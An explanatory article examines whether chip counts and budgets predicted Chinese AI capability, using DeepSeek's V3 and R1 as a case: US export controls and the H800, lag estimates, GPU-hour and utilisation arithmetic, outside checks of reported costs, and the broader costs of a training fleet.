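# DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models as a test of judging AI capability from chips and spending

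## What chip counts and budgets said about Chinese AI before DeepSeek

DeepSeek is a Chinese AI company and a subsidiary of the hedge fund High-Flyer. It develops large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and publishes their weights, the trained numbers that make up a model, for anyone to download. In December 2024 it released V3, a general-purpose model. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, which is V3 with further training in writing out long chains of reasoning before answering. On many tests the two models came close to leading American systems. DeepSeek reported a training cost of $5.576 million for V3, which it trained on chips that Nvidia, the dominant American maker of AI chips, had weakened to satisfy US export controls. A week after R1's release, Nvidia lost more than $600 billion in market value in a single day.

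Much of the surprise at DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models came from how people had been judging Chinese AI. From 2022 on, American officials, executives and researchers often estimated what Chinese developers could do from the number of advanced chips they could get and the money they had to spend. Chips, computing power and money are input-based indicators, which measure what goes into AI development. Benchmark scores, which come from giving a finished model a fixed set of problems, are output-based indicators. DeepSeek appeared to achieve high scores with few resources, so the releases became a test of how well people can infer a model's ability from the resources behind it.

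### Why analysts counted chips

A government deciding this year whether to allow a chip to be exported to China needs to estimate what the chip will make possible later. Benchmark scores are available only after a model exists, whereas chips appear in sales figures and licence applications well before anyone trains a model on them.

Chinese models were also especially hard to judge by their outputs. According to a study of Chinese large models from GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, language differences often make Chinese and Western models hard to compare, although the Chinese ones had done quite well on English-language benchmarks. Companies sometimes made judging harder by limiting what they showed. When the search company Baidu launched Ernie Bot, its rival to ChatGPT, it showed only prerecorded examples.

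Counting inputs had a good record, too. Training with more computing power and data has consistently led to better performance, according to *AI scaling*, an overview by Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that keeps a large public database of AI models. Computing power is usually measured as training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Training compute has grown 4.4 times a year since 2010, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*. Higher spending accounts for most of that growth, and since 2018 the biggest driver at the frontier has probably been the number of chips in a training cluster. Observers could therefore tell a good deal about a company's training compute from its chips and budget.

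Chinese developers' reliance on Western hardware was a further reason to look at Nvidia's sales. Epoch AI examined 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 and found that developers had trained over 90% of them on Western hardware. China's supply of training compute was therefore roughly its supply of chips that Washington could restrict.

A measure of size had already misled people once, by making Chinese AI look stronger than it was. In 2021 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence released WuDao 2.0, which had ten times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as OpenAI's GPT-3, and some of the American press took this as a sign of China's strength in AI. In *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, a June 2023 article in Foreign Affairs, Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding pointed out that parameters mean little without matching data and computing power.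 WuDao 2.0 also combined the predictions of several models, which inflated its parameter count.

### From an export rule to a judgement about capability

The reasoning that leads from American chip policy to a verdict on Chinese AI passes through five quantities, and each step can fail separately.

1. Chips allowed. Export rules determine which chips a Chinese company may lawfully buy.
2. Chips held. A company's real stock also includes whatever it bought before a rule took effect or obtained by smuggling, and it can rent further chips from cloud providers.
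3. Compute used. The chips run for a certain time at a certain share of their peak speed, which engineers call utilisation. Multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the peak speed and the utilisation gives the training compute.
4. Money spent. The usual unit is the GPU-hour, one AI chip running for one hour. GPU-hours multiplied by an hourly rental price give the cost of a training run.
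5. Capability reached. This depends on training compute and on algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of it.

To illustrate the middle steps, suppose a developer runs 1,000 chips for 30 days at 40% utilisation, and each chip has a peak speed of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. The run performs about 10<sup>24</sup> operations and uses 720,000 GPU-hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, the price DeepSeek assumed for V3, it costs $1.44 million.

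That sum covers only the final training run, which produces the released model. It excludes research compute, used for experiments, failed runs and generating synthetic data, and capital expenditure, the money a company spends on buying servers and chips. In the invented case, the developer would have to own or rent a thousand chips, and buying them would cost many times more than $1.44 million. Even an accurate "cost of training" is therefore a poor guide to what a newcomer would need to repeat the work.

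The last step, from compute to model quality, is the least reliable, because two developers can use the same amount of compute and produce models of very different quality, depending on methods that a chip count doesn't measure. One developer may use a mixture of experts, a design in which each piece of text passes through only a small part of the model, so that a large model needs less arithmetic. Another may use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one.

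### A strong claim and a weak one

People have drawn two different conclusions from this chain, often without separating them. The strong claim is that a developer needs at least a certain number of chips or amount of money to reach the frontier, the level of the best models at the time. The weak claim is that more compute yields more capability among equally efficient developers at the same date.

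A single good model built with fewer chips or less money than a given threshold is enough to refute the strong claim at that threshold. The weak claim is about what the same team would have achieved with the same methods and a bigger cluster, so refuting it would require showing that the bigger cluster made no difference.

Another problem with the strong claim is that any fixed threshold goes out of date. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), a commentary by Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim, estimates that over twelve years better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of performance roughly every eight months, a total reduction of about 262,000 times. On that trend, matching the performance of a model that took 10<sup>25</sup> operations at the start of 2023 would take an eighth as many two years later. A 2023 estimate of the least it would cost to match the best model may therefore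 have been correct at the time but too high by 2025.

The leaders benefit from the same savings, however. Writing in the newsletter ChinaTalk in late January 2025, Heim and Huang distinguished an "access effect", where cheaper methods let smaller developers reach an existing level of ability, from a "performance effect", where richer developers use those methods to build something stronger. They also made their own threshold claim, that if the next generation of models needs 100,000 chips for training, the controls will significantly affect Chinese work at the frontier. This is more careful than the strong claim because it concerns future models and its assumption is explicit.

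### The export controls and the year of the H800

The first link in the chain, which chips the US allowed China to buy, was weaker than many people assumed. On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued a rule on advanced chips and chip-making equipment. The rule restricted AI chips only if they exceeded two thresholds, one for processing power and one for the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), a law firm's digest of the rule, gives the second threshold as 600 gigabytes a second.

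Officials meant it to stop sales of Nvidia's A100, then the market leader, and the upcoming H100, the first major chip in its Hopper generation. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites government sources who had expected Chinese buyers to fall back on the V100, a much slower chip from 2017. They also assumed that Nvidia would need several years to design a chip that passed one test while failing the other.

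Nvidia needed far less time. Chipmakers build in electrical fuses so that they can switch off defective parts and still sell the chip. Nvidia blew fuses on finished A100s to slow their connections without reducing their processing power, then sold them in China as the A800. The H800, the equivalent version of the H100, required minor re-engineering. Both chips were legal because their data transfer rates were below the 600-gigabyte threshold, as Fortune (2023) reported.

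The slower connections matter because developers split a large model across many chips that must keep exchanging results during training. But an H800 does arithmetic as fast as an H100, and Heim and Huang judge that the two perform similarly for DeepSeek's workloads. CSIS cites reporting by The Information that there was effectively no demand for large-scale chip smuggling into China while these versions were on sale. Nvidia disclosed more than $9 billion in sales to China for the twelve months to the end of October 2023, including some chips of little use for AI.

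The Biden administration noticed the problem early, a month after the rule according to RAND and by December 2022 according to former officials who spoke to CSIS. It did not correct the problem until 17 October 2023, when Nvidia (2023) told investors that a new rule would require licences for the A800 and H800 as well as the faster chips they were based on. The new rule used total processing performance, a score for a chip's computing power, and performance density, so slowing a chip's connections no longer avoided the restrictions.

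The restrictions were due to start on 17 November 2023, and Nvidia was pushing to deliver some of its 2024 orders before then, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune (2023). But on 23 October the US government told Nvidia that the controls on its main data-centre chips applied immediately (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'*, 2023). By then, Chinese companies had been able to buy near-frontier chips for a little over a year after the first rule.

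China could still legally buy the H20, a Hopper chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market to fit the new limits. According to RAND, the H100 has 6.7 times its computational performance. But the H20's fast memory suits it to running finished models and generating synthetic data. In December 2024 Washington restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, the component that makes such chips fast at these tasks, but in early February 2025 the H20, which contains that memory, could still be exported. Heim and Huang concluded that real restrictions on AI chips had begun only in October 2023, and that it was too early to call them a failure.

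### High-Flyer's chips

DeepSeek's parent company, High-Flyer, was well placed to use these gaps. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder and chief executive, co-founded High-Flyer in 2015 as a fund that trades by algorithm. Such firms often run their own data centres, and those that trade at high frequency work hard to increase computing speed. Liang said in a 2023 interview that High-Flyer's stock of chips grew from one to 100 in 2015 and 1,000 in 2019.

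*DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that High-Flyer invested in 10,000 A100 chips in 2021, before any export restrictions. According to CSIS, the Financial Times reported that High-Flyer had more than 10,000 of these chips by mid-2022 and that its two data centres cost 1.2 billion yuan, about $180 million. Only four other companies in China, all large technology companies, had as many chips at the time. High-Flyer spun off DeepSeek in May 2023 and funded it alone because outside investors saw no business model.

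These facts are hard to reconcile with the picture of DeepSeek as a small outsider that beat much larger companies with very little hardware. A company-by-company count of chips in China would have placed High-Flyer near the top. Most published assessments covered the country as a whole, so a hedge fund's data centres were easy to miss. Patel and colleagues estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Hopper chips of various kinds.

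### What people concluded, 2023 to January 2025

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, gave the bluntest version of the strong claim, though he was talking about India. At an event there in June 2023, the investor Rajan Anandan asked him how Indian start-ups should think about building foundation models, the large general models that other products are built on. DailyAI reported that Altman replied it was "totally hopeless to compete with us on training foundation models", and added that they should try anyway. After an outcry, he explained that the question had been about competing with OpenAI on $10 million, which he did think would not work, according to CoinGape.

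DeepSeek's $5.576 million figure is weaker evidence against Altman's remark than it seems. He was talking about what a start-up could do with $10 million, whereas the figure covers one training run at a company that already had data centres and researchers. Storyboard18 reported that Altman, speaking in India on 5 February 2025, said people had perhaps taken his remark out of context and that he still thought it expensive to stay at the frontier of pre-trained models.

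Assessments of Chinese AI usually estimated a capability lag, the time between a leading model reaching some level of ability and a follower's model matching it. In June 2023, Toner and colleagues reported that Chinese researchers they had spoken with thought Chinese language models were at least two or three years behind. Toner and colleagues attributed the lag partly to chips. In a sample of Chinese models, they found 17 that ran on Nvidia chips and only three that ran on Chinese ones. One of those three, Huawei's PanGu-α, seemed to have used much less computing power than good practice would recommend. But they gave as much space to censorship, regulation and pessimism about the Chinese economy, and the lag estimate came from expert opinion rather than a calculation based on chips.

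Ding had also measured the lag by model performance. He told Asterisk magazine that Chinese laboratories took about one and a half to two years to match GPT-3 on various benchmarks. That lag is somewhat shorter than the estimate in Foreign Affairs, and it applies to an older generation of models.

In October 2023, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, said China was "a couple years behind" and was having trouble keeping up because it had lost access to the best chips. He still predicted that China would win in the end (Harvard Gazette, 2023). In May 2024, he put the American lead at two or three years, "which in my world is an eternity" (Analytics India Magazine).

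By 18 November 2024, more than a month before V3, Schmidt had changed his mind. He told a Harvard audience that the United States was now falling behind. He said that he and others had expected hardware limits to hold China back and that "it worked for a while", but that Chinese firms "appear to have been able to assemble enough chips to pull it off" (The Harvard Crimson, 2024). Schmidt had revised his estimate of how many chips China had but still assumed that chips decided which country led, so DeepSeek's efficiency played no part in his reversal.

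Chinese executives reasoned similarly. In April 2024, Joe Tsai, the chairman of the technology company Alibaba, said that Chinese firms were "possibly two years behind" and that the chip restrictions had "definitely affected" them (Le, 2024, *Chinese firms lag behind US peers in AI development 'by two years'*). He also predicted, more accurately, that companies had enough chips in stock to go on training language models for another year or 18 months (Sun, 2024). DeepSeek released V3 eight months later, well within that period.

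Before V3, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, estimated that Chinese developers needed four times as much computing power as the leading developers to get comparable results. Their training was less efficient, which doubled the requirement, and they got less out of their data, which doubled it again. Heim and Huang quote him as saying, "Our problem has never been funding; it's the embargo on high-end chips."

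Epoch AI made the most systematic comparison of inputs, using data from 7 January 2025, between the releases of V3 and R1. It took the ten models with the most training compute at each date, in China and elsewhere, and fitted trends to the language models among them. Since late 2021, training compute had grown by a factor of 2.9 a year for the Chinese models and 4.8 for the others. At that pace, Chinese developers would need about two years to match the level others had already reached. Another reasonable way of fitting the trend put the time at a year and a half.

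This finding was about compute, so estimating the lag in ability takes further arithmetic. A two-year lag, with compute growing 2.9 times a year, implies a gap in training compute of about eight times. But Chinese developers' methods were also improving. If the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months, as RAND estimates, efficiency grows about 2.8 times a year. Efficiency and compute together then grow about eight times a year, which would close an eightfold gap in roughly one year. This estimate is crude, and it assumes that Chinese and American developers are equally efficient at any given date. Still, it is much closer than the popular estimate of two or three years to the lag that benchmarks later indicated, which Epoch AI puts at an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14.

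Epoch's comparison also relied partly on measured capability, as even a careful count of inputs had to by 2025. American companies had stopped publishing the training compute of some important models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so Epoch estimated the compute of 11 such models from their benchmark scores. Leaving them out would not have noticeably changed the result.

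### Those who were already watching DeepSeek

Some specialists rated DeepSeek highly well before January 2025. Patel and colleagues wrote that SemiAnalysis had long considered the company extremely talented, while the American public took no interest in it. They singled out multi-head latent attention, a technique from DeepSeek's V2 model of May 2024. It greatly reduces the memory a model needs while it answers, and it had caught the attention of many leading American laboratories. Air Street Press, an AI investment firm's newsletter, first wrote about DeepSeek in December 2023 and later described R1 as an acceleration of a continuing trend.

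Both made these remarks after the panic, when it looked good to have known already, but both could point to earlier articles. They also had more evidence than chip counts. DeepSeek published its methods, and in November 2024 it previewed R1 with benchmark results, two months before the finished model reached the top of the American app store.

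## How much computing the V3 and R1 training runs used

DeepSeek published enough about V3's training for outsiders to check the reported cost with simple arithmetic. They can work out how many operations the training required, compare that with what the chips could perform in the reported time, and see whether the reported cost follows. The figures are consistent with one another, but they cover only the final training run, and several are easy to misread.

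### V3's 2.8 million GPU-hours

DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) divides V3's training into three stages. During pre-training, the model learned to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in 14.8 trillion tokens of text. Context extension then trained it on longer passages so it could handle up to 128,000 tokens at once. Post-training taught it to answer questions and follow instructions. Pre-training took more than 95% of the training time.

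| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Context extension | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The $2 is an assumed rental price, so the total isn't what DeepSeek paid. The Next Platform's *How Did DeepSeek Train Its AI Model On A Lot Less*, an article in a trade publication about large computers, says it has "no idea" whether $2 was the going rate in China. At $3 an hour, the same training would have cost $8.4 million.

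Directly after the figure, DeepSeek says the total excludes "the costs associated with prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". An ablation experiment removes or changes one part of a design to see what difference it makes.

The same report describes an experiment that the total probably excludes. V3 does most of its arithmetic on 8-bit numbers, while developers more often use 16-bit ones. To check that the lower precision did no harm, DeepSeek trained 8-bit and 16-bit versions of two smaller models on about a trillion tokens and compared them. The larger model was about the size of V2, DeepSeek's previous model. Going by operation counts that DeepSeek published later, training the larger model twice would have taken about 8% as much computing as V3's whole pre-training. During post-training, DeepSeek also distilled reasoning ability into V3 from a model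 in the R1 series, and the cost table has no line for training that model.

DeepSeek reported that pre-training took 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens. Multiplying that rate by 14.8 trillion tokens gives exactly 2,664,000 GPU-hours, the reported pre-training total. This suggests that DeepSeek calculated the total from a rounded rate instead of adding up the hours in the cluster's records.

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a later DeepSeek paper, also suggests that the reported total is best read as the hours V3 needs when the machines are working. The paper gives V3's measured training speed on 2,048 chips as 272.8 billion tokens a day. At that speed, 14.8 trillion tokens take 54 days, or 2.67 million GPU-hours, so the reported total leaves no time for stoppages. Yet the same paper lists crashed servers and failed chips among the causes of restarts in long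 training runs. DeepSeek reported that V3's training was stable and that it never had to return to an earlier version of the model, so the missing time may be small.

### Counting the operations

A standard rule estimates training compute from the size of the model and the amount of training text. When the model makes a prediction, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four more operations, for a total of about six per parameter per token.

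V3 has 671 billion parameters, but it is a mixture of experts, and each token passes through only 37 billion of them. The calculation is therefore:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations

Epoch AI did this calculation soon after R1's release, when many people suspected DeepSeek of understating its costs, and rounded the result to 3 × 10<sup>24</sup>. The calculation has to use the smaller parameter count. Using all 671 billion parameters would make the result 18 times as large, and the reported hours would wrongly seem impossible because each H800 would have had to run at more than three times its top speed.

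Of the two inputs, the parameter count is more trustworthy because V3's weights are public and anyone can check it. Epoch AI did so from the model's configuration file and found 653 billion parameters in the expert layers alone, which fits the stated total. The number of training tokens can't be determined from the weights. Epoch AI called 14.8 trillion reasonable for a model of this size and took it as given. If DeepSeek had used twice as much text, the run would have needed twice the computing, and no one could have detected the difference from the calculation.

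### How hard the chips were working

The 2,048 H800s could easily have performed that many operations in the reported time. Dividing 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations by 2.664 million GPU-hours gives about 340 trillion operations a second for each chip, which is about 23% of the theoretical top speed of 1,500 trillion that Epoch AI assumed.

The percentage depends heavily on the assumed top speed, partly because Nvidia made the H800 in two forms, a card that fits a standard slot (PCIe) and a faster module (SXM). Epoch AI assumed the card, but the evidence favours the module. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes servers with eight chips joined by Nvidia's own high-speed links, and The Next Platform also presumed that DeepSeek had the module.

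The other reason is that V3's training mixed levels of precision. It used 8-bit numbers for most of the heavy arithmetic and higher precision for some sensitive parts, including the attention mechanism, which relates each token to the ones before it. A Hopper chip can perform twice as many 8-bit operations a second as 16-bit ones, so neither top speed is quite the right one to divide by.

Zhao and colleagues reported a utilisation of about 39%, measured against the 16-bit top speed. Their figures imply a top speed of about 990 trillion operations a second, which is too fast for the card and so confirms that DeepSeek had the module. DeepSeek's own count is about 250 billion operations per token, slightly more than the 222 billion given by the rule of six, which leaves out part of the attention mechanism.

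| Operations in pre-training | Assumed top speed of each chip, per second | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 1,500 trillion (card, 8-bit) | 23% |
| 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 1,980 trillion (module, 8-bit) | 17% |
| 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 990 trillion (module, 16-bit) | 35% |
| 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 990 trillion (module, 16-bit) | 39% |

Some developers count attention still more generously, which raises Zhao and colleagues' figure to 44%. All these percentages are for the same run, with the same chips and hours.

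DeepSeek measured its 44% utilization against the chips' 16-bit top speed. Applying that figure to the 8-bit top speed when estimating compute from chips would give an estimate two and a half times too high.

### Why the run looked expensive

Epoch AI thought the GPU-hours reported for V3 were "if anything high" for a model of this design. The public argument was about how DeepSeek could have trained V3 for so little, but Epoch AI thought what needed explaining was why the run had cost so much. If the GPUs had run at 40% of the top speed Epoch AI assumed, pre-training would have taken about 1.5 million GPU-hours and cost $3 million.

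A mixture-of-experts model needs less arithmetic than a dense model of the same size but much more communication between chips. Each of V3's 58 expert layers contains 256 specialised experts and sends each token to eight of them. DeepSeek spread each layer's experts across 64 chips in eight servers, so most tokens have to travel to other chips and back in every expert layer.

Epoch AI estimated that sending every token to its experts would move about 10<sup>20</sup> bytes over pre-training, which would take more than 11 days if all the data went over the network between servers at 50 gigabytes a second for each chip. The results then have to be sent back, and both transfers happen again when training adjusts the model's parameters. Together these transfers could easily take longer than the 55 days that pre-training lasted.

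DeepSeek's engineers reduced the delay from moving data between chips. They sent each token to at most four servers, used the faster links inside each server for the last step, and moved data for one batch of text while the chips processed another. They also sent tokens to the experts as 8-bit numbers, which meant moving half the data that Epoch AI assumed for that step. Even so, according to DeepSeek, communication would have taken about as much time as calculation if the two had not overlapped.

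The export controls made V3's design harder to train efficiently. According to Epoch AI, the H800's slowed links carry about 100 gigabytes a second between chips in the same server in a common type of exchange, compared with 225 for the H100. DeepSeek relied on these links to reduce the load on the network between servers, so it put engineering effort into working around their slower speed. The reported costs don't show how much that work cost.

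Some people also doubted the operation count because Meta's Llama 3 70B had used about twice as much computing and was clearly worse. Epoch AI attributed the difference to DeepSeek's better methods. It concluded that the cluster size and cost were as expected for V3 and that there was no evidence of underreporting.

### What R1 added

R1 was trained from V3's base model, the version produced by pre-training, so its cost comes on top of V3's. In January 2025, DeepSeek did not say how much this extra training cost. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, Nature, September 2025) gives most of the missing details.

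The main method for training R1 was reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. The model writes several answers to the same question, each with its reasoning. A program checks the final answers to mathematics problems and runs the code for programming problems against tests. Training then makes the model more likely to produce answers like those that scored above the group's average.

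DeepSeek first applied this method directly to the base model and called the result R1-Zero. On AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To address this in R1, DeepSeek started again from the base model and trained it on a few thousand readable examples before starting reinforcement learning. It then trained the model on a larger set of worked answers and finished with a second round of reinforcement learning, which also rewarded helpful and harmless replies.

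In early 2025 Epoch AI estimated the cost of R1's reinforcement learning. Most of the computing goes into writing answers and learning from them, so Epoch AI multiplied the number of training steps by the questions per step, the answers per question and the average answer length. This gave about 2 trillion tokens and 6.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, or about $1 million at the same utilisation as pre-training. Epoch AI kept $1 million as its estimate for all of R1's extra training because it thought the figure was about equally likely to be too high or too low.

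Epoch AI named the batch size, the number of questions and answers in each step, as the biggest source of uncertainty in its estimate. DeepSeek's January paper didn't give it, so Epoch AI used values from an earlier DeepSeek project. The Nature paper gives the actual values, which differ from the ones Epoch AI used.

| | Epoch AI's assumption | Guo and colleagues, for R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 8,000 | 10,400 |
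| Questions in each step | 1,024 | 32 |
| Answers to each question | 64 | 16 |
| Answers in all | 524 million | 5.3 million |
| Cost at $2 per GPU-hour | about $1 million | $202,000 |

R1-Zero generated about a hundredth as many answers as Epoch AI had assumed, but its training cost about a fifth of the estimate, so the chips must have been working far less efficiently than during pre-training. If the average answer was 4,000 tokens long, as Epoch AI supposed, the chips ran at only about 1% of the top speed Epoch AI had used for V3, and at under 4% even if the answers were three times as long. Epoch AI had considered a utilisation of around 5% and judged it unrealistically low.

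Such a low figure is plausible because a model writes its answers one token at a time. In each round, DeepSeek generated 8,192 answers on 512 chips, or 16 per chip, and trained on them for 16 steps. The whole run therefore had 650 rounds, averaging about 18 minutes each. For most of the run, answers could be up to 32,768 tokens long. An answer of that length would take 11 minutes at 50 tokens a second, roughly DeepSeek's speed when serving R1 to customers. Many chips could have been idle for much of a round while a few long answers finished.

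Epoch AI was right that R1's extra training cost much less than V3's training, but two large errors in its estimate had partly cancelled out. An operation count is a poor guide to how many hours a run will take unless the utilisation is known, and utilisation can be many times lower in reinforcement learning than in pre-training.

### The $294,000 in Nature

The supplement to the Nature paper lists the cost of R1's extra training as $294,000, again calculated at $2 per GPU-hour, and divides it into three parts.

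| Part | H800 GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating data for supervised training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

Press accounts mixed figures for different parts of R1's training. CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*, a Reuters story, reported that R1 had trained for a total of 80 hours on 512 H800 chips. But that is about 41,000 GPU-hours, which cost only $82,000 at $2 an hour. Most of the rest of the $294,000 was for training R1-Zero, which used the same number of chips for about 198 hours.

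R1-Zero belongs in the total even though DeepSeek released it as a separate model. According to Epoch AI, the readable examples used to start R1's training included cleaned-up answers from R1-Zero. The total leaves out DeepSeek's earlier experiments, which tested its methods on a smaller, 30-billion-parameter model using A100 chips and are not listed in the table.

The Reuters story also set the $294,000 beside another 2023 remark by Sam Altman, that training foundation models had cost "much more" than $100 million. But the $294,000 covers only DeepSeek's further training of a foundation model it already had. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, which first appeared in Nature, gives a cost of $300,000 in its subtitle and, in the text, a further $6 million or so for the base model. The published totals for V3 and R1 add up to 2.94 million GPU-hours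 and $5.87 million. R1's extra training added only about 5% to V3's computing time.

R1 was probably the first major language model to go through peer review. In response to the referees' comments, DeepSeek clarified technical details, including the kinds of data it had used. That makes the description of the method more reliable, but nothing in the article suggests that the referees checked the reported computing hours against DeepSeek's records.

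### Checks from outside

In *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025), William Press, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, compared V3's figures with general formulas for the cost of training language models. He predicted 2.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, about 2.5 million GPU-hours and a cost of $2.9 million. He called the agreement with DeepSeek's 2.8 million hours "remarkably good". His cost estimate differs from DeepSeek's mainly because he assumed that a chip costs $10,000 a year, or about $1.14 an hour.

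The agreement is partly luck, because two errors in Press's estimate partly offset each other. He counted a multiplication and an addition together as one operation, though chip speeds normally count them as two, which made the estimate too low. He also assumed that V3 did most of its training on passages of 32,000 tokens, which made the estimate too high, because DeepSeek moved to passages of that length only after pre-training. Correcting both errors in his formula gives about 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the same as DeepSeek's count. At the chip speed he assumed, that would take 3.4 million GPU-hours, about a quarter more than DeepSeek reported for pre-training. DeepSeek measured a higher speed, so the corrected calculation still supports the reported hours.

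Unemployment Labs published a second estimate in November 2026, almost two years after V3's release. Will DePue's report, *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, is mainly about identifying chips from traces in published weights, but it also estimates the size of training clusters. It uses the rule of six, a utilisation of 35% and a run of two to three months to estimate that V3 was trained on 2,000 to 2,500 chips, compared with the 2,048 DeepSeek had disclosed.

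The match is impressive but not fully independent, because the estimate uses DeepSeek's own token count and a utilisation of 35%, which is also the figure that DeepSeek's reported hours imply at the 16-bit top speed. The same method is much less precise when a model's cluster size is unknown. DePue's best estimate for DeepSeek's later V4-Flash is 1,000 to 1,500 newer chips, within a full range of 250 to 4,500.

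Researchers at the University of Virginia could not independently confirm that DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s, but they calculated that its methods would allow the reported efficiency on those chips (*Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek*, 2025). They found no technical evidence that the company had evaded export controls. A firmer test would require buying H800s and rebuilding DeepSeek's software, which they thought would be slow and expensive. They suggested that power consumption, materials and staffing might reveal more about a company's chips than trying to reconstruct its training.

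According to all these checks, a run like the one DeepSeek described could produce a model like V3. This is good evidence against the suspicion that the company must have hidden a much larger final run. It is weaker evidence about which chips DeepSeek used, because the H100 is as fast at arithmetic as the H800 the company reported using, and would give almost the same totals.

None of the checks can rule out other training by DeepSeek. An abandoned attempt at V3, or a hundred small experiments that led to its design, would not change the number of parameters, tokens or GPU-hours in the final run. Zhao and colleagues wrote that "policy and regulatory constraints" had kept the cluster to just over 2,000 chips, on a type of network that could connect more than 16,000. But they were describing only one cluster. If SemiAnalysis was right that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Hopper chips,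 those chips could together supply the GPU-hours reported for all of V3's training in about 56 hours.

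## From the final training run to DeepSeek's full spending

DeepSeek's figure of $5.576 million for V3 is the price of renting 2,048 chips for about two months. SemiAnalysis estimated that buying all the servers DeepSeek and High-Flyer could use had cost $1.6 billion. Both figures could be right, although in early 2025 many people treated them as competing estimates of what V3 had cost.

### A ladder of costs

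DeepSeek published the cost of only the final training run, which leaves out earlier experiments, staff, and everything else the company owns and operates. *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, an essay by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert in Interconnects, estimates that pre-training experiments probably used two to four times the computing reported for V3, worth $11 million to $22 million at the same rental price. Post-training can also take many experiments, and Lambert's own team trained about 1,000 versions of a model called Tülu 3 before it was happy with its method. DeepSeek's report on V3 lists 139 technical authors, and Lambert thought a staff of that size could easily cost more than $10 million a year.

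| Cost | What it covers | Figure for DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | About two months' use of 2,048 chips, at an assumed rent | $5.576 million for V3 |
| Research compute | Experiments, failed runs, synthetic data | $11–22 million for V3's pre-training experiments, from the multiple in Interconnects |
| Staff and data | Salaries, collecting and cleaning text | Over $10 million a year for staff, according to Interconnects; no figure for data |
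| Purchase of the cluster | The 2,048 chips | About $61 million at $30,000 a chip |
| Purchase of the fleet | Servers for every chip that DeepSeek and High-Flyer share | $1.6 billion, according to Patel and colleagues |
| Running costs | Operating those servers | $944 million, according to Patel and colleagues |

Adding up the whole column would count some costs twice, because a rental price already includes part of what the owner paid for the chips, the building and the electricity. The fleet also served other models and High-Flyer's trading, so its full price isn't the cost of V3. But using only the top line is just as misleading. Patel and colleagues compared it to treating the cost of one part as the cost of the whole product.

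A newcomer who wanted to repeat V3's final training run could rent 2,048 chips for 60 days. That is 2.95 million GPU-hours, which would cost $5.9 million at $2 an hour. Buying the chips at $30,000 each, the market price Interconnects gives for an H100, would cost $61.4 million. That is about ten times as much, and the buyer would still need network equipment, a building and electricity.

The buyer still owns the chips afterwards. If they last four years, two months of training uses up a twenty-fourth of their life, or about $2.6 million of their price. Leaving electricity aside, buying becomes cheaper than renting after 15,000 hours, or about 20 months of constant use. A company that keeps its chips busy can therefore pay less per hour than a renter, but it needs ten times as much money at the start. Where nobody will rent out a large cluster, only companies that can afford to buy one can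 train a model like V3.

High-Flyer had paid such prices before. It spent 1.2 billion yuan on its two data centres, about 1 billion of it on the one with some 10,000 A100s, according to 暗涌Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), an article with an interview of Liang Wenfeng. That works out at roughly $15,000 per chip. The same article put the cost of entering the field at 50 million yuan and that of a single training run at about 10 million yuan, or some $1.4 million, so V3's final run was expensive by that standard.

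### SemiAnalysis's estimate

Patel and colleagues published their estimate for SemiAnalysis on 31 January 2025, four days after Nvidia's record loss in market value. They estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer shared about 50,000 Hopper chips, including around 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. The two companies used the chips at several sites for trading, research, training and serving customers.

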